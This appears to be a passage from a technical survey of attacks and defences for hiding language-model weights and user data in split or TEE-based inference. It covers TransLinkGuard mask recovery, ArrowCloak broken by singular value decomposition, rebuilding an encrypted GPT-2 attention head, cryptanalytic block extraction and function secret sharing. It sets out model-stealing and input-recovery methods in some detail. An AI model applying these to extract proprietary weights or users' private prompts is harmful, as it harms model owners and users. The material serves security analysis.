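Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard, a system that also hides weights by secretly reordering them. The attacker makes the TEE process zeros slightly more than K times, so that its messages contain only masks, and uses these to build the filter. The attacker then submits vectors that each contain a single 1. After filtering, each response shows where the reordering moved the 1. For LLaMA-3 8B, the attack recovered a layer's secrets in about six minutes.

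Fresh masks would stop the attack, but using them in a TEE is slow. In a test with a 128-token prompt, the first word took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with combined ones. A larger K doesn't help much, because the attacker only needs a few more messages, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer.

Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that mask activations this way, but they did not attack it. SLIP's device can't ask the cloud to mask a vector of zeros, but it could submit the same prompt repeatedly. The activation would be the same each time, so subtracting one message from another would leave the difference between their masks. If the cloud does make each mask by combining the same 50 vectors, about 51 repetitions would normally reveal the subspace they span.

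Masks on the weights themselves can fail in a similar way. *Game of Arrows* describes an attack on several schemes that store disguised weights on the device. It found that the disguises left the directions of the weight vectors similar to those in public models, so an attacker could match the two. It proposed a new disguise, ArrowCloak, to hide the directions, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it. ArrowCloak reuses one mask across a matrix, which makes the mask's direction the strongest pattern in the masked matrix. Singular value decomposition recovered that direction with a typical error of less than 0.02 degrees in GPT-2 and two other models.

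According to *SLIM*, existing obfuscation methods that are secure are slow because the processor must repeatedly interact with the TEE, while the faster methods are insecure. *SLIM* tries to reduce these interactions by letting obfuscated activations pass through several layers in a row.

### Rebuilding a hidden attention head

In a demonstration from the software library ConcreteML, a user runs most of GPT-2 and a server keeps one attention head. The user encrypts the head's inputs in a form that lets the server compute on them without decrypting them. This protects the user's data, but the user knows the plain inputs and can decrypt the outputs. Folkerts and Tsoutsos used this access to rebuild the head in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*.

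Folkerts and Tsoutsos sent random numbers to the server and trained a copy of the head to produce the same outputs. Each query returned 512 numbers, compared with about 147,000 hidden weights. With 1,000 queries, the copy's mean squared error was 0.0020, and more queries lowered it only to 0.0018. They attribute the remaining error to rounding in the encrypted version. They describe the attack as stealing the exact weights, but matching outputs show only that the copy computes nearly the same function, which is enough to run the model without the server.

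More mathematical attacks can recover larger hidden parts. When the input is a single token, it can attend only to itself, so the attention layer becomes a linear map of its normalised input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) uses such inputs to recover the combined map of all the heads by least squares. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers a common type of feed-forward block by comparing its outputs for opposite inputs. Both attacks target a single block. A group of split blocks in SLIP would be harder to solve, but the device would already have most of the weights.

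The position of the hidden layers also matters. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* tested designs that keep a few layers in secure hardware on a customer's premises. When those were the model's last layers, an attacker could query them and train a working replacement. Hiding the same number of early layers gave better protection, so the paper's own scheme, SOLID, hides early layers. This agrees with SLIP's tests, in which early blocks mattered most. But the finding is only about relative protection, and PCAT showed that an attacker can sometimes replace hidden early layers in image classifiers.

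### Function secret sharing

Masks can also protect the user's data from the server. Khan, Budzys and Michalas use them this way in two split learning protocols. In the first, *Make Split, not Hijack* (2024), the client runs the first layers, adds a random mask to the activations at the cut and sends the result to two servers. The servers use function secret sharing, which splits a function into two parts that reveal nothing on their own but whose outputs add up to the original function's output.

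The secret function includes the mask. Suppose an activation is 5 and the mask is 12, so both servers receive 17. The secret function subtracts 12, then applies ReLU. Each server gets a key for half of this function and evaluates it at 17. Their answers might be 31 and −26, which add up to 5 without revealing the 5 or the 12 to either server. The linear layers use a related method for multiplying shared numbers.

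The second protocol, from *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025), also hides the labels from the servers, using a U-shaped split. Both protocols require that the servers do not collude, because they could combine their shares and recover the activations. The 2025 threat model also assumes that a compromised server follows the protocol.

The 2025 paper's scheme aims to protect inputs and labels. The weights are not secret from the client, which gives the servers the remaining layers at the start, but each server holds only a share of those layers. This matters for the paper's claim to stop PCAT, because masking the activations would not be enough, but PCAT also needs a usable copy of the later layers, which neither server has alone. VMask instead uses secret sharing specifically to hide weights from the party that runs them.

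The 2024 protocol reached over 96% accuracy on handwritten digits. It ran the first layers without encryption, which made training more than seven times faster and more than halved the traffic compared with using function secret sharing for the whole network.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) aims to protect both the prompts and the weights. Its system, Talaria, runs the steps that need weights on an ordinary cloud processor and the rest in a protected virtual machine, which sends the processor only masked activations. The user's device receives no weights, so whoever holds it has no partial model to repair. The secrecy of the prompts depends on how well the masks hide the activations. *Breaking Euston* (2026) attacked a different private inference system and recovered inputs however large the masks were, because the masked data still revealed the directions of the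 inputs' singular vectors.
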